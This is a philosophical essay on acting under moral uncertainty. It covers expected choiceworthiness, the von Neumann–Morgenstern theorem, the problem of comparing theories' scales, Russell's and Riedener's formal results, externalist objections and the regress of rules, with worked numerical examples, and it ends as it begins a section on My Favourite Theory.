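# Moral uncertainty in expected-utility maximisation, and whether a superintelligence would handle it better than people

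## Moral uncertainty and expected utility: the background

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Unlike empirical uncertainty, it can remain when a person knows all the empirical facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could buy a pleasant restaurant meal, or four treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice can know all of this and still not know whether she has a duty to buy the nets, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

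Theologians were already debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits held that one may act on a principle at least as probable as the principle that forbids the act. Philosophers returned to the subject in the late twentieth century, some through the ethics of abortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, sustained attention began only with Ted Lockhart's 2000 book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

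Much of the work since then concerns whether expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, extends to moral uncertainty. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a probability for each possible outcome and a number for how good that outcome is, but moral theories disagree about how good outcomes are.

Someone who was sure of one moral theory would have no difficulty here, but MacAskill and colleagues think no one should be, at least on contested questions. Ethics requires many delicate judgements, and one mistake can change the answer. Equally intelligent and reflective people disagree. People are also overconfident in almost every area psychologists can check. For example, subjects who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Those experiments used questions with known answers, so extending the finding to ethics is an inference, though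 a reasonable one.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morals

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will almost certainly relieve it without quite curing it. Of two others, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot find out which is which. Expected utility theory tells her to weigh each possible outcome by its probability:

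EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an option, the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*, and U(o) is the utility of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts a perfect cure at +100, a partial cure at +90 and death at −100. Each of the two risky drugs then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the safe drug has an expected utility of 90. Jill should prescribe the safe drug, although she is certain that it is not the best of the three.

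Jill is uncertain only about facts, and a laboratory test could show which drug kills. MacAskill and colleagues describe a companion case in which laboratory tests would not help. Susan, another doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte to 100. Splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan knows all this and is certain that welfare is additive. She does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or as much as a human's, and she finds the two views equally likely.

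If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, giving Anne everything is worth 50, splitting is worth 49, and giving Charlotte everything is worth 0. If it counts in full, they are worth 50, 98 and 100. If the two views are equally likely, the expected values are 50, 73.5 and 50, so splitting has by far the highest. It is also the one option that is wrong on both views, though only slightly, just as Jill's safe drug was certain not to be the best.

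The two cases look alike, which is the main attraction of treating moral uncertainty with the ordinary tools. But Susan's calculation is easy because her two views put the same value on Anne's welfare and differ only over Charlotte's, so both can use the same unit of value.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives

Numbers like Jill's +90 can look like inventions. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences over gambles, provided that the preferences meet four conditions:

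- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z.
- Continuity: if y lies between x and z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y.
- Independence: mixing two gambles in the same proportion with the same third gamble does not change which of them the agent prefers.

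*Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), a formalised version of the proof, shows that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. An agent that meets them chooses as if it assigned a number to every outcome and maximised the average.

One can work out an agent's utilities by asking about gambles. The best and worst outcomes are given fixed values. The value of any outcome in between depends on what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, the agent would accept in exchange for having that outcome for certain. On a scale from −100 to +100, Jill's +90 for a partial cure means that she is indifferent between a certain partial cure and a gamble with a 95% chance of a perfect cure and a 5% chance of death. That is an alarming risk to accept for a minor skin complaint, which suggests that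 the encyclopedia's figures were chosen for easy arithmetic.

The procedure doesn't determine the two end values. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility* that if U represents an agent's preferences, then so does every V = αU + β with α greater than zero, and no other function does. We can therefore choose any zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units for temperature. The ratios between differences stay the same, so on any admissible scale for Jill, the utility gain from death to a partial cure is nineteen times the gain from a partial cure to a full one.

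A utility function represents an agent's preferences over gambles, whether or not those preferences are good, so two agents with opposite moralities can both satisfy the theorem's axioms. Utility also need not be proportional to how good the agent thinks an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the total welfare in them. Expected utility theory does not require this person to assign twice the utility to twice the welfare. Any increasing function of welfare will do, and one that flattens as welfare rises expresses caution about risk.

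### Credence, choiceworthiness and the formula

To apply this machinery to moral theories one needs a counterpart for probability and a counterpart for utility.

Credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, here a moral theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the formalism works equally well if the probabilities measure an agent's confidence, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. Only these last two readings make sense for moral theories, because whether a theory such as utilitarianism is true is not a matter of chance.

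Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to one theory. Some theories only rank options. Others also support claims about the size of the differences, such as that lying is a little worse than silence and murder is far worse than either. MacAskill and colleagues call a theory of this second kind interval-scale when replacing its choiceworthiness numbers, CW, with kCW + c would make no difference, for any positive k and any c. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the same freedom in choosing a utility function. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) connects the two directly. If a moral theory's ordering of actions satisfies the theorem's axioms, a utility function can represent that ordering, and the paper uses this function as the theory's choiceworthiness.

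The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the sum of its choiceworthiness across theories, with each theory weighted by its credence. In the notation of *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* according to it, so that

EC(a) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

where the credences add up to one. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule to choose the option for which this sum is highest. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, spell out the analogy: credence takes the place of probability, choiceworthiness takes the place of utility, and MEC takes the place of maximising expected utility. The formula has remained the reference point even for people who want to change its inputs. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts the credences to the situation at hand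 and then takes the same weighted average.

MacAskill and colleagues, who defend MEC, recommend it in this form only where the agent has definite credences, every theory in play is interval-scale, and differences in choiceworthiness can be compared in size across theories. Susan's case meets all three conditions, but many other cases fail at least one or do not clearly meet them all.

### A donor with four options

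Suppose a donor can give a sum of money to a campaign for farm-animal welfare (A) or to one of two human health programmes (B and C), or can leave it idle (D). The two health programmes are equally good. The donor's credence is split between two moral theories, 0.48 on Theory 1 and 0.52 on Theory 2, which score the options like this:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.48) | Theory 2 (credence 0.52) | Expected choiceworthiness |
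|---|---|---|---|
| A: farm-animal welfare | 10 | 0 | 4.8 |
| B: health programme | 0 | 10 | 5.2 |
| C: health programme | 0 | 10 | 5.2 |
| D: leave it idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are more extreme than real moral opinion to keep the arithmetic simple. Hardly anyone who cares about hens thinks funding a good health programme is no better than leaving the money unspent. If the two columns share a scale, A's expected score is 0.48 × 10 = 4.8, while B and C each score 0.52 × 10 = 5.2. Under MEC, the donor should fund either of the health programmes, B or C.

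The margin is small enough for new facts to reverse it. Suppose the donor learns that each health programme has a 10% chance of achieving nothing. The programmes' expected score under Theory 2 falls from 10 to 9, and their total falls to 0.52 × 9 = 4.68, below A's 4.8. A trial that ruled out the failure would bring their total back to 5.2. Better information can therefore change what the donor should do without changing the credences of 0.48 and 0.52, but a trial of a health programme gives no evidence about whether the interests of hens matter as much as Theory 1 implies.

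The freedom to choose zero and unit matters here too. Adding 1,000 to every score in the Theory 1 column adds 480 to every total, so the choice of zero doesn't affect the ranking. But the choice of unit can affect it, because doubling every score in that column raises A's total from 4.8 to 9.6 without changing any preference of someone who follows Theory 1. The original ranking, with 5.2 above 4.8, therefore holds only if we assume that ten points mean the same in both columns.

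### Bostrom's statement of the difficulty

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post written while he was working on the problem with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) argued that you cannot "simply plug your uncertainty into expected utility decision theory and crank the wheel". His first reason was that many moral theories reject maximising expected utility as a universal rule. An agent who gives such a theory some credence and then averages over it has already decided against the theory on that point.

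How much this reason excludes is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utility may stand for the strength of any kind of moral reason, including reasons that concern who does the act, so much of non-consequentialist ethics can fit the formalism. Some of it is harder to fit, such as the common view that recklessly endangering someone wrongs them even if, by luck, no harm results. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a utility without regard to how likely the other outcomes were, so it has trouble distinguishing a reckless act that happens to do no harm from a safe one.

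Bostrom's second reason applies even when both theories require people to produce the best consequences. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than the people already there, might add 5 units to the total and take 2 from the average. (If four people have 15 units each, adding a fifth with 5 units raises the total from 60 to 65 and lowers the average from 15 to 13.) Bostrom asked what someone should do, for different values of X, if they give X% probability to the total view and the rest to the average view.

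If we apply the formula to these numbers as they stand, the action has positive expected choiceworthiness when 5X is greater than 2(100 − X), that is, when X is above about 29. But this treats one unit of total happiness under the first theory as worth exactly one unit of average happiness under the second, and neither theory implies that. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes the same conflict over technology that would let more people live on another planet, slightly less well than on Earth. Someone could know everything about life on that planet and still have no way to convert one theory's units into the other's.

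Bostrom added that the problem gets worse when the theories include ones based on duties, contracts or virtues, or ones that deny there are any moral truths. He proposed what he called a kind of metaphor rather than a formula. In an imaginary parliament, each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain with one another.

His post leaves open whether the obstacle is special to morality. Susan's vial suggests that it need not be, and one can start from examples like it to argue for treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. If the obstacle is special to morality, it appears to be the missing exchange rate, which has two well-known repairs. Normalisation rescales every theory's numbers by a common rule, and bounded utility caps how large the numbers can get. The second question to settle is whether either repair removes the obstacle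 or only hides it behind a further moral choice.

The third question is whether more intelligence would help. A superintelligence, meaning an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, could presumably tell the donor whether the health programmes work. It is much less clear whether it could tell the donor what numbers should replace 0.48 and 0.52, or how many points on Theory 1 equal one point on Theory 2. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long moral reflection, that explains what she came to think about chimpanzees and why. Intuitively, she should pay. Advice from a superintelligence would be worth having for the same reason, provided that its better reasoning about everything else carries over to questions that no experiment or proof can check.

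## The view that moral uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty

The main defence of MEC is an argument from parity. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) hold that when an agent can compare the strength of moral reasons across theories, it should treat moral uncertainty exactly as it treats factual uncertainty. Expected utility theory is the standard treatment of factual uncertainty, so MEC is the default for moral uncertainty. They don't insist on risk neutrality. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational agent may give extra weight to a gamble's worse possible results, and MacAskill and Ord would accept such a rule for moral uncertainty if and only if it is right for factual uncertainty. An opponent therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, because faults in expected utility theory itself don't count against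 the parity argument.

### Why morality should be no exception

We can be unsure about biology, history or prime numbers, and nobody proposes a separate decision theory for each. MacAskill and Ord think it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

Expected-utility reasoning applies to uncertainty about necessary truths as well as to uncertainty about chance events. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. Anyone who hasn't worked out the digit should have a credence of 0.1 and be willing to pay up to $1, just as if the digit came from a ten-sided die. So moral uncertainty needn't be an exception just because moral truths, if there are any, are presumably necessary.

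So it can make sense to bet on a necessary truth, but the example doesn't explain where moral credences come from. The right credence for the bet on π is 0.1 because all ten digits appear about equally often, and anyone with a computer can settle the bet (the digit is a 9, counting from the decimal point). The donor's 0.48 isn't based on any such frequency. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so even the bet on π needs a revised theory. They point out that we would need that revision whatever we thought about morality.

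Their next example is harder to reject. Sophie is certain that she should not eat any animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know why she is unsure. She may lack facts about what chickens can experience, or she may not know which attributes make something a person in the moral sense. If moral uncertainty should be treated differently from factual uncertainty, eating the chicken might be fine if her doubt is moral and wrong if it is factual. It could then be worth a good deal of money to find out which kind of doubt she has, even if she learned nothing more about chickens. MacAskill and Ord find that bizarre. Someone who thinks moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what we should do could accept the result, but would also have to separate moral from factual doubt in many everyday worries that mix the two.

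The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about one's own good. Rebecca thinks it equally likely that a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realisation. She can have a life full of either with almost none of the other, or a life with nearly the full amount of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. As with Susan's vial, she should plainly choose the middle course.

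### What is at stake

Suppose someone is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49% confident that it is worse. They could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. Holding back is slightly wrong on the view they favour, but going ahead is gravely wrong on the other. MacAskill and Ord think it would be reckless to go ahead because of a two-point lead in credence. If they are right, what one should do depends on how much is at stake according to each theory as well as how probable each theory is.

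The donor's case works the same way. If the farm-animal campaign's score under Theory 1 is 20 instead of 10, the campaign wins by 9.6 to 5.2, although Theory 1 is still the less probable theory. A donor who simply chose the option most likely to be right would still fund a health programme, even if the campaign's score were 1,000. But scores that large start to make the argument uncomfortable for MEC too, because a theory with almost no credence can determine the choice in the same way if its scores are high enough (the problem of fanaticism).

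The argument from stakes leads to MEC's weighted sum only when combined with the parity argument. A rule that gave larger stakes more influence, but less than proportionally more, would also require the person in the 51–49 case to hold back.

### Demandingness and supererogation

Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who don't give a large part of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Few people who reject the argument can be certain that it fails, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible. Giving therefore looks like the safe choice for anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that Singer is right. Critics object that a rule for handling uncertainty should not demand large sacrifices because of a slight chance that they are obligatory.

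MacAskill and Ord reply that this objection counts one consideration twice. If the sacrifice is too much to ask, that is a reason for a low credence in Singer's conclusion, and the expected-value calculation already includes that low credence. They also deny that giving is the safe choice. Someone who rejects Singer's argument should have some credence that, all things considered, she ought to spend the money on herself or her family, so we need to know how much is at stake on each side.

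When MacAskill and Ord made their rough estimate of the stakes, doing as much good as saving a child's life cost about $3,400. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and MacAskill and Ord think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. At one in a hundred, the intuition becomes shaky. They infer that the stakes are at least 10 times, and perhaps less than 100 times, as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. Someone with 10% credence in his conclusion should therefore give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money. This defeats the quick argument that the slightest doubt about keeping the money is enough to require giving it, but much of the demand survives, because 10% is not a high credence to have in a view with serious philosophical support.

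If only the most choiceworthy option is permissible, there seems to be no room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty. This is not a problem for MEC on most accounts, which distinguish supererogatory acts by something other than the strength of the reasons for them, such as whether they deserve praise. It is harder to accommodate the view that two acts can both be permissible when there is more reason to do one of them. In their 2018 article, MacAskill and Ord found such a view hard to understand. In the book, MacAskill and colleagues concede that it "poses some problems". They suggest ranking the better act higher and perhaps adding a separate theory of what is permissible under uncertainty, which they do not supply. A person who wants to know whether she has done enough would need that theory, though an agent that only needs to know which option is best would not.

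### A utility function that depends on the world

A designer of artificial agents can build the parity view into a single utility function. The entry on moral uncertainty in Arbital, a former online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes an agent whose utilities vary between possible worlds. Eating cake is worth 8 to it in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent therefore has a reason to study political history, though it will never be completely sure who shot whom. If we replace the two hypotheses about the shooting with moral theories, expected choiceworthiness becomes an ordinary expected utility, and the true moral theory is one more unknown feature of the world.

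This works only if the agent could observe something that bears on the question. Arbital's contrasting case is a fair quantum coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys with explosives. The agent's true utility function is U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails, and the agent thinks it has no way of ever finding out which. For any option *a* whose results do not depend on the coin,

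EU(a) = 0.5 × Σ p(o | a) × U₁(o) + 0.5 × Σ p(o | a) × U₂(o)

= Σ p(o | a) × [0.5 × U₁(o) + 0.5 × U₂(o)]

The second line is the expected utility for an agent with one fixed utility function, 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂, and no uncertainty about values. This agent and the uncertain one will make the same choice every time. If U₁ and U₂ are the donor's two columns, both agents value the campaign and the health programmes at 5 each. With weights of 0.48 and 0.52, the agent acts as if it slightly preferred the health programmes, at 5.2 to 4.8. If the box had survived, the two agents would behave differently, because only the uncertain one would have a reason to pay to open it.

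Whether an agent's moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty therefore depends on what it treats as evidence. MacAskill and colleagues count arguments, intuitions and experiences as "moral information" if they should change someone's credence in a basic moral claim. People can usually tell a good argument from a bad one, or at least believe they can. For an artificial agent, someone has to specify what counts as evidence for which moral claims, or find a way for the agent to learn this. The cake agent's designers have told it which historical worlds go with which utilities. An agent divided between the donor's two theories needs a comparable account of what it should expect to find if hens' interests matter as much as Theory 1 implies. Without one, it is in the same position as the agent with the destroyed coin.

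Most real decisions involve uncertainty about both facts and values. Corrêa and de Oliveira's *Meta normativity* argues that one model can integrate MEC and expected utility theory. Dietrich and Jabarian's *Expected value under normative uncertainty* points out that there is more than one way to do this, depending on when one takes the expectation. Suppose again that a health programme has a 10% chance of achieving nothing. We can value the gamble by Theory 2 and then weight by credence, which gives 4.68, as before. Or we can weight each outcome by credence and then average over success and failure, which gives 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68. The order makes no difference here because Theory 2 is risk-neutral. If it were risk-averse and valued the gamble at 8.1, the first method would give about 4.2 and the second would still give 4.68. So even someone who accepts parity has to decide whether a moral theory's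 attitude to risk is part of what they are uncertain about.

### What it is worth to find out

If some evidence does bear on morality, an agent of this kind will want to investigate, without needing curiosity as a separate goal. A donor who acts now can expect 5.2 at best. A donor who could first learn which theory is true would fund the campaign if it was Theory 1 and a health programme if it was Theory 2, and would score 10 either way. The information is worth up to 10 − 5.2 = 4.8. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, the donor could use up to 48% of the gift to find out and still expect to do no worse. In general,

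value of learning the truth = Σ C(Tᵢ) × max CWᵢ(a) − max Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

where each maximum ranges over the available options. The result is never negative, because choosing the best option for each theory separately cannot do worse than choosing one option for all of them. It is zero if the same option is best on every theory, since nothing the agent learned would change its choice.

Real moral inquiry is fallible. If an adviser names the true theory with probability *r*, whichever theory that is, a donor who follows the advice scores 10*r* on average. That beats 5.2 only when *r* is above 0.52. An adviser who is right 60% of the time adds 0.8 points to the average score, and one who is right 90% of the time adds 3.8.

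MacAskill and colleagues give a less evenly balanced example. The leader of a foundation has $10 million to grant. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, at $100 per year. Campaigns against battery cages would move 3,800 hens into cage-free housing for a year for every $100. She has 1% credence that this is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen, and 99% credence that it is worth nothing. The campaigns have an expected value of 38,000 human years, so the malaria charity should get the money. But if the 1% view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years, which is 3.7 million more than the charity would provide. Learning the truth therefore has an expected gain of 1% of 3.7 million, or 37,000 years. The malaria charity would need $3.7 million to provide that many years, so she should be willing to pay that much for the answer.

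She could also study the philosophical literature, though this would not make her certain. If the majority opinion there is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000. Below about 73% it is worth nothing, because no finding would raise her credence enough to change the grant. We have no good way to measure how reliable moral philosophy is on such questions, so the example supports consulting the literature more than it supports any particular research budget.

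### Russell and Riedener on the formal principles

*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) shows that MEC does not always recommend learning the truth about what one should do, even when the truth is free. Rita has a sticker worth 32 to her. She can trade it for a coin toss that will win her either a mug worth 96 or nothing. She knows what the outcomes are worth, but not whether to maximise expected utility or to follow a risk-averse rule like Buchak's. The risk-averse rule squares the probability of winning, so under it the gamble is worth ¼ × 96 = 24. She thinks the two rules are equally likely to be correct. She can ask an oracle which one is correct and then act on the answer.

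| | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule | Average of the two | Average under Russell's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking is worse than gambling under either rule, so it is worse on average. Under the expected utility rule, for instance, asking is a mistake because the oracle might lead Rita to keep the sticker. But she would keep it only if that rule were false. Russell repairs the formula by using each rule only for the cases in which it is correct. Asking the oracle is then worth as much as the gamble under expected utility (48) and as much as the sticker under the risk-averse rule (32). The average is 40, which makes asking the best option. For choices like the donor's, where the results do not depend on which theory is true, the repaired formula agrees with MEC.

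Russell also proves a result in the other direction. If it is always worth learning a normative truth, even a partial one, then the agent must rank options by a sum of utility functions, one for each theory. This is close to MEC, although the weights in the sum need not match the agent's credences. The result requires no prior comparisons of value across theories, but it does assume that every theory ranks all the options completely, transitively and continuously, without infinite values, and that the agent knows what it would choose after learning.

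Even then, an agent that gives any credence to risk aversion cannot always value both normative and empirical information. In one of Russell's cases, a man should prefer a sure payment to a gamble on two coins, but would take the gamble after learning how the first coin landed, whichever way it landed. He therefore does better to choose without looking. An agent that is certain it should maximise expected utility avoids this problem. MacAskill and Ord are willing to accept a risk-weighted rule for both kinds of uncertainty, but an agent with such a rule would sometimes have reason to avoid free information of either kind.

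An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020) defends the view that, when we are unsure which axiology is true, one option is better than another exactly when it has greater expected moral value. Riedener applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to both the ranking that each axiology gives and the overall ranking under uncertainty. He also assumes a Pareto condition, roughly that an option is better overall if it is at least as good on every axiology and better on some. John Harsanyi used the same structure in 1955 to argue that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

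The Pareto condition is hard to reject. Requiring each axiology to satisfy the axioms is more contentious, because it excludes theories on which no number of small benefits could outweigh one grave wrong. Someone who doubts that moral uncertainty resembles empirical uncertainty will also question why the overall ranking should satisfy the axioms, because that is much of what the parity argument was meant to establish. Riedener usefully breaks the conclusion into conditions that critics can accept or reject one at a time.

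His theorem also doesn't settle what the weights represent. A theory might have a large weight because the agent finds it probable or because its units are large, and the sum alone doesn't separate the two. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, therefore uses the ranking of uncertain prospects to explain what it is for a comparison of value across axiologies to hold. That may be the right account, but a donor who doesn't yet know how to rank the options can't use the ranking to find out how many points on Theory 1 equal one point on Theory 2.

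### The shared scale

The donor's totals and the foundation's $3.7 million both depend on a shared scale. The foundation's leader, for example, assumes that a year of healthy human life has the same value whether or not hens count. MacAskill and Ord concede that total and average utilitarianism may share no such scale, but they argue that some comparisons are still easy. Giving to famine relief is obviously more important on Singer's view than on common-sense morality, because the two views are otherwise nearly identical. Utilitarianism is also easy to compare with a version that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare, since both put the same value on everyone else's.

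An example in the 2020 book suggests that even theories that differ only over whose welfare counts can be hard to compare. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare, and that on a rival view they matter equally. We can move from the first view to the second by raising the value of animals or by lowering the value of humans, and MacAskill and colleagues regard both as legitimate. On ordinary morality, eating chicken scores 99 and a vegetarian meal scores 10. If we raise the value of animals, eating chicken scores −9,900 on the rival view, and a credence of about 1% in that view is enough to favour the vegetarian meal. If we lower the value of humans instead, eating chicken scores −0.99, and the credence needed is about 99%.

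## Views that refuse to average across moral theories

In the chicken example, the verdict depended on how one put the two views on a common scale. Some philosophers respond by looking for the right scale, and others give up averaging. Externalists hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, even if she is unsure which one that is. Defenders of My Favourite Theory tell her to act on the theory she finds most probable. A third group treats moral theories like parties to a negotiation and asks what they would agree on.

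### Externalism

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, holds that people should act as morality actually requires. In her example, a person is 90% confident that morality requires a certain act and that failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and 10% confident that the act is deeply wrong. On Harman's view, if morality does require the act, this person should do it, even though a 10% chance of doing something terrible naturally seems high enough that she should refrain. Brian Weatherson defends a similar view.

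On this view, the donor should fund the farm-animal campaign if Theory 1 is true and a health programme if Theory 2 is true, and the credences of 0.48 and 0.52 make no difference. Uncertainty about facts still matters, so if Theory 2 is true, the donor should take account of a 10% chance that a health programme achieves nothing. Externalists therefore accept that it can matter whether Sophie's doubt about eating chicken is moral or factual, a result MacAskill and Ord found bizarre.

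Harman rejects the claim that people should act on their moral beliefs, because it implies that someone who acts on a false moral view is blameless. She thinks such people are still to blame. One of her examples is protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Suppose that abortion is permissible and that yelling at the women is wrong. Some of the protesters may have formed their views as responsibly as anyone else, but we still blame them for the distress they cause.

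One can accept this judgement about the protesters without accepting the conclusion. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, treats the "ought" that depends on moral beliefs as a requirement of rationality, and a person can act rationally on terrible beliefs and still deserve blame. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies to Harman that a theory of moral uncertainty describes a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do, and she could make that attempt and still do something very wrong.

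### Hedden's argument that we don't need such an "ought"

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden distinguishes three senses of "ought". Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers, but they turn out to be rat poison. Objectively, you ought not to have given them, but subjectively you ought to have, because the subjective "ought" depends on your beliefs about the facts. A "super-subjective" ought would also depend on your moral beliefs. Hedden tentatively argues that this third sense has no useful role.

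We have three reasons for wanting a subjective ought: you couldn't have known about the poison, you needed advice you could use, and your innocent mistake excuses you from blame. Hedden doubts that any of these reasons applies to moral uncertainty.

On the first, he suggests that basic moral truths may be a priori, meaning that people can know them by reasoning alone. If so, everyone could in principle work them out, unlike the contents of a pill bottle. But the same is true of the 1000th digit of π, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still bet as if it were uncertain. So being able to work something out in principle doesn't seem enough to make a person's uncertainty about it irrelevant.

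On the second, Hedden points out that a person who is unsure about morality already has ordinary reasons to keep thinking about it, since the question matters and the answer would improve her conduct. A super-subjective ought would add only instructions for hedging, and he suspects that a good person wouldn't want them. He draws on Michael Smith's claim that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, rather than about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who tries to minimise her expected wrongness seems to care about morality in the abstract, which Smith calls a fetish.

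Hedden applies the charge only to hedging, and accepts that people can reflect on a moral question, or change their behaviour after an argument, out of direct concern for others. But hedging can come from the same concern. Susan, the doctor who splits the vial, may care about both Anne and Charlotte but not know how much Charlotte's welfare matters. She can decide to split it without thinking about wrongness as such.

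Hedden finds Harman's view of blame plausible for grave wrongs but less clearly so for smaller ones. Vegetarians, for example, don't usually feel much resentment towards friends who eat meat. Either way, he argues, an excuse wouldn't establish a new kind of ought. A brutal upbringing can partly excuse a violent act, but nobody infers that the person in some sense ought to have done it.

Hedden also argues that averaging cannot handle a theory on which giving to charity is admirable but optional. If giving scores higher than saving on such a theory, averaging implies that someone certain of the theory has a duty to give, even though the theory makes giving optional. If the two score equally, averaging implies that even someone almost certain that giving is the better act should save, provided they have the slightest credence in a mild egoism that favours saving. MacAskill and colleagues concede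 that this kind of theory is a problem for them. Hedden expects such failures because he thinks we should assume that there are no rules for acting under moral uncertainty until someone shows what we need them for.

### Which rule to follow when unsure of the rule

Externalists can also appeal to a regress. Suppose someone is unsure about morality and turns to MEC. She may be unsure about MEC too, and give some credence to My Favourite Theory. She then seems to need a further rule for choosing between the two, and she can doubt that rule as well. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts this higher-level uncertainty among the three most serious worries about views like his.

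Tarsney sets out the problem by assuming that no rule applies to an agent who doubts it unless a higher rule takes the doubt into account. A reasonable agent will have some doubt at every level, so no option would ever be permissible for it. More computing power wouldn't help, because the argument is already about an ideal agent that can complete any chain of reasoning instantly and without effort, but has no special insight into which basic norms are true.

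He considers two possible solutions. Philip Trammell has proved that the verdicts of successively higher rules converge, but only under strong conditions. One is that every rule scores an option strictly between the highest and lowest scores it receives from the level below. My Favourite Theory breaks this condition because it adopts one theory's verdict, so convergence isn't guaranteed for an agent with any credence in it. Sepielli has suggested that people can act on a rule as long as they aren't consciously doubting it. But he concedes that this explains only how people manage to act, and that they may still be taking moral risks recklessly.

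Tarsney concludes that at least one norm must bind agents whether or not they believe it. For externalists like Harman, that norm is the true morality. Tarsney instead chooses the enkratic principle, which requires an agent to respond appropriately to its beliefs about its reasons, and he takes maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the general form of this principle. An agent unsure about morality should then follow MEC, even if it also doubts MEC.

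Tarsney argues that it is not arbitrary to count doubts about morality but not doubts about the rule, because they are doubts about different things. If the donor believes that hens' suffering matters, that belief is about a reason to fund the campaign, whereas a belief that My Favourite Theory is the correct rule of rational choice is not in itself about a reason for or against any option.

His main argument for preferring this to Harman's kind of externalism is an example from Abelard Podgorski. An agent finds two moral theories equally likely. She can take a safe option that scores 0 on both, or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, which score 1 and −2 on the first theory, and −2 and 1 on the second. On either theory the gamble has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so an externalist must tell her to take the safe option, whichever theory is true. Now suppose she knows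 that the gamble will produce whichever outcome scores 1 on the true theory, perhaps because someone who knows that theory has arranged it. An externalist must still tell her to take the safe option, although she knows that the gamble is better. MEC recommends the gamble, because it takes account of the link between the theories and the outcomes.

Tarsney finds this "all but decisive". Links of this kind must be rare, so the example is more of a problem in principle than in practice. His reply to the regress also leaves open which rule should be held fixed. He uses MEC as an illustration but leans towards a different rule, and says the argument would work about as well with others.

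### My Favourite Theory

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues for another rule, which is roughly that a morally conscientious person chooses an option that the most credible moral theory permits. The donor's most credible theory is Theory 2, with a credence of 0.52, so by this rule the money should go to either health programme.

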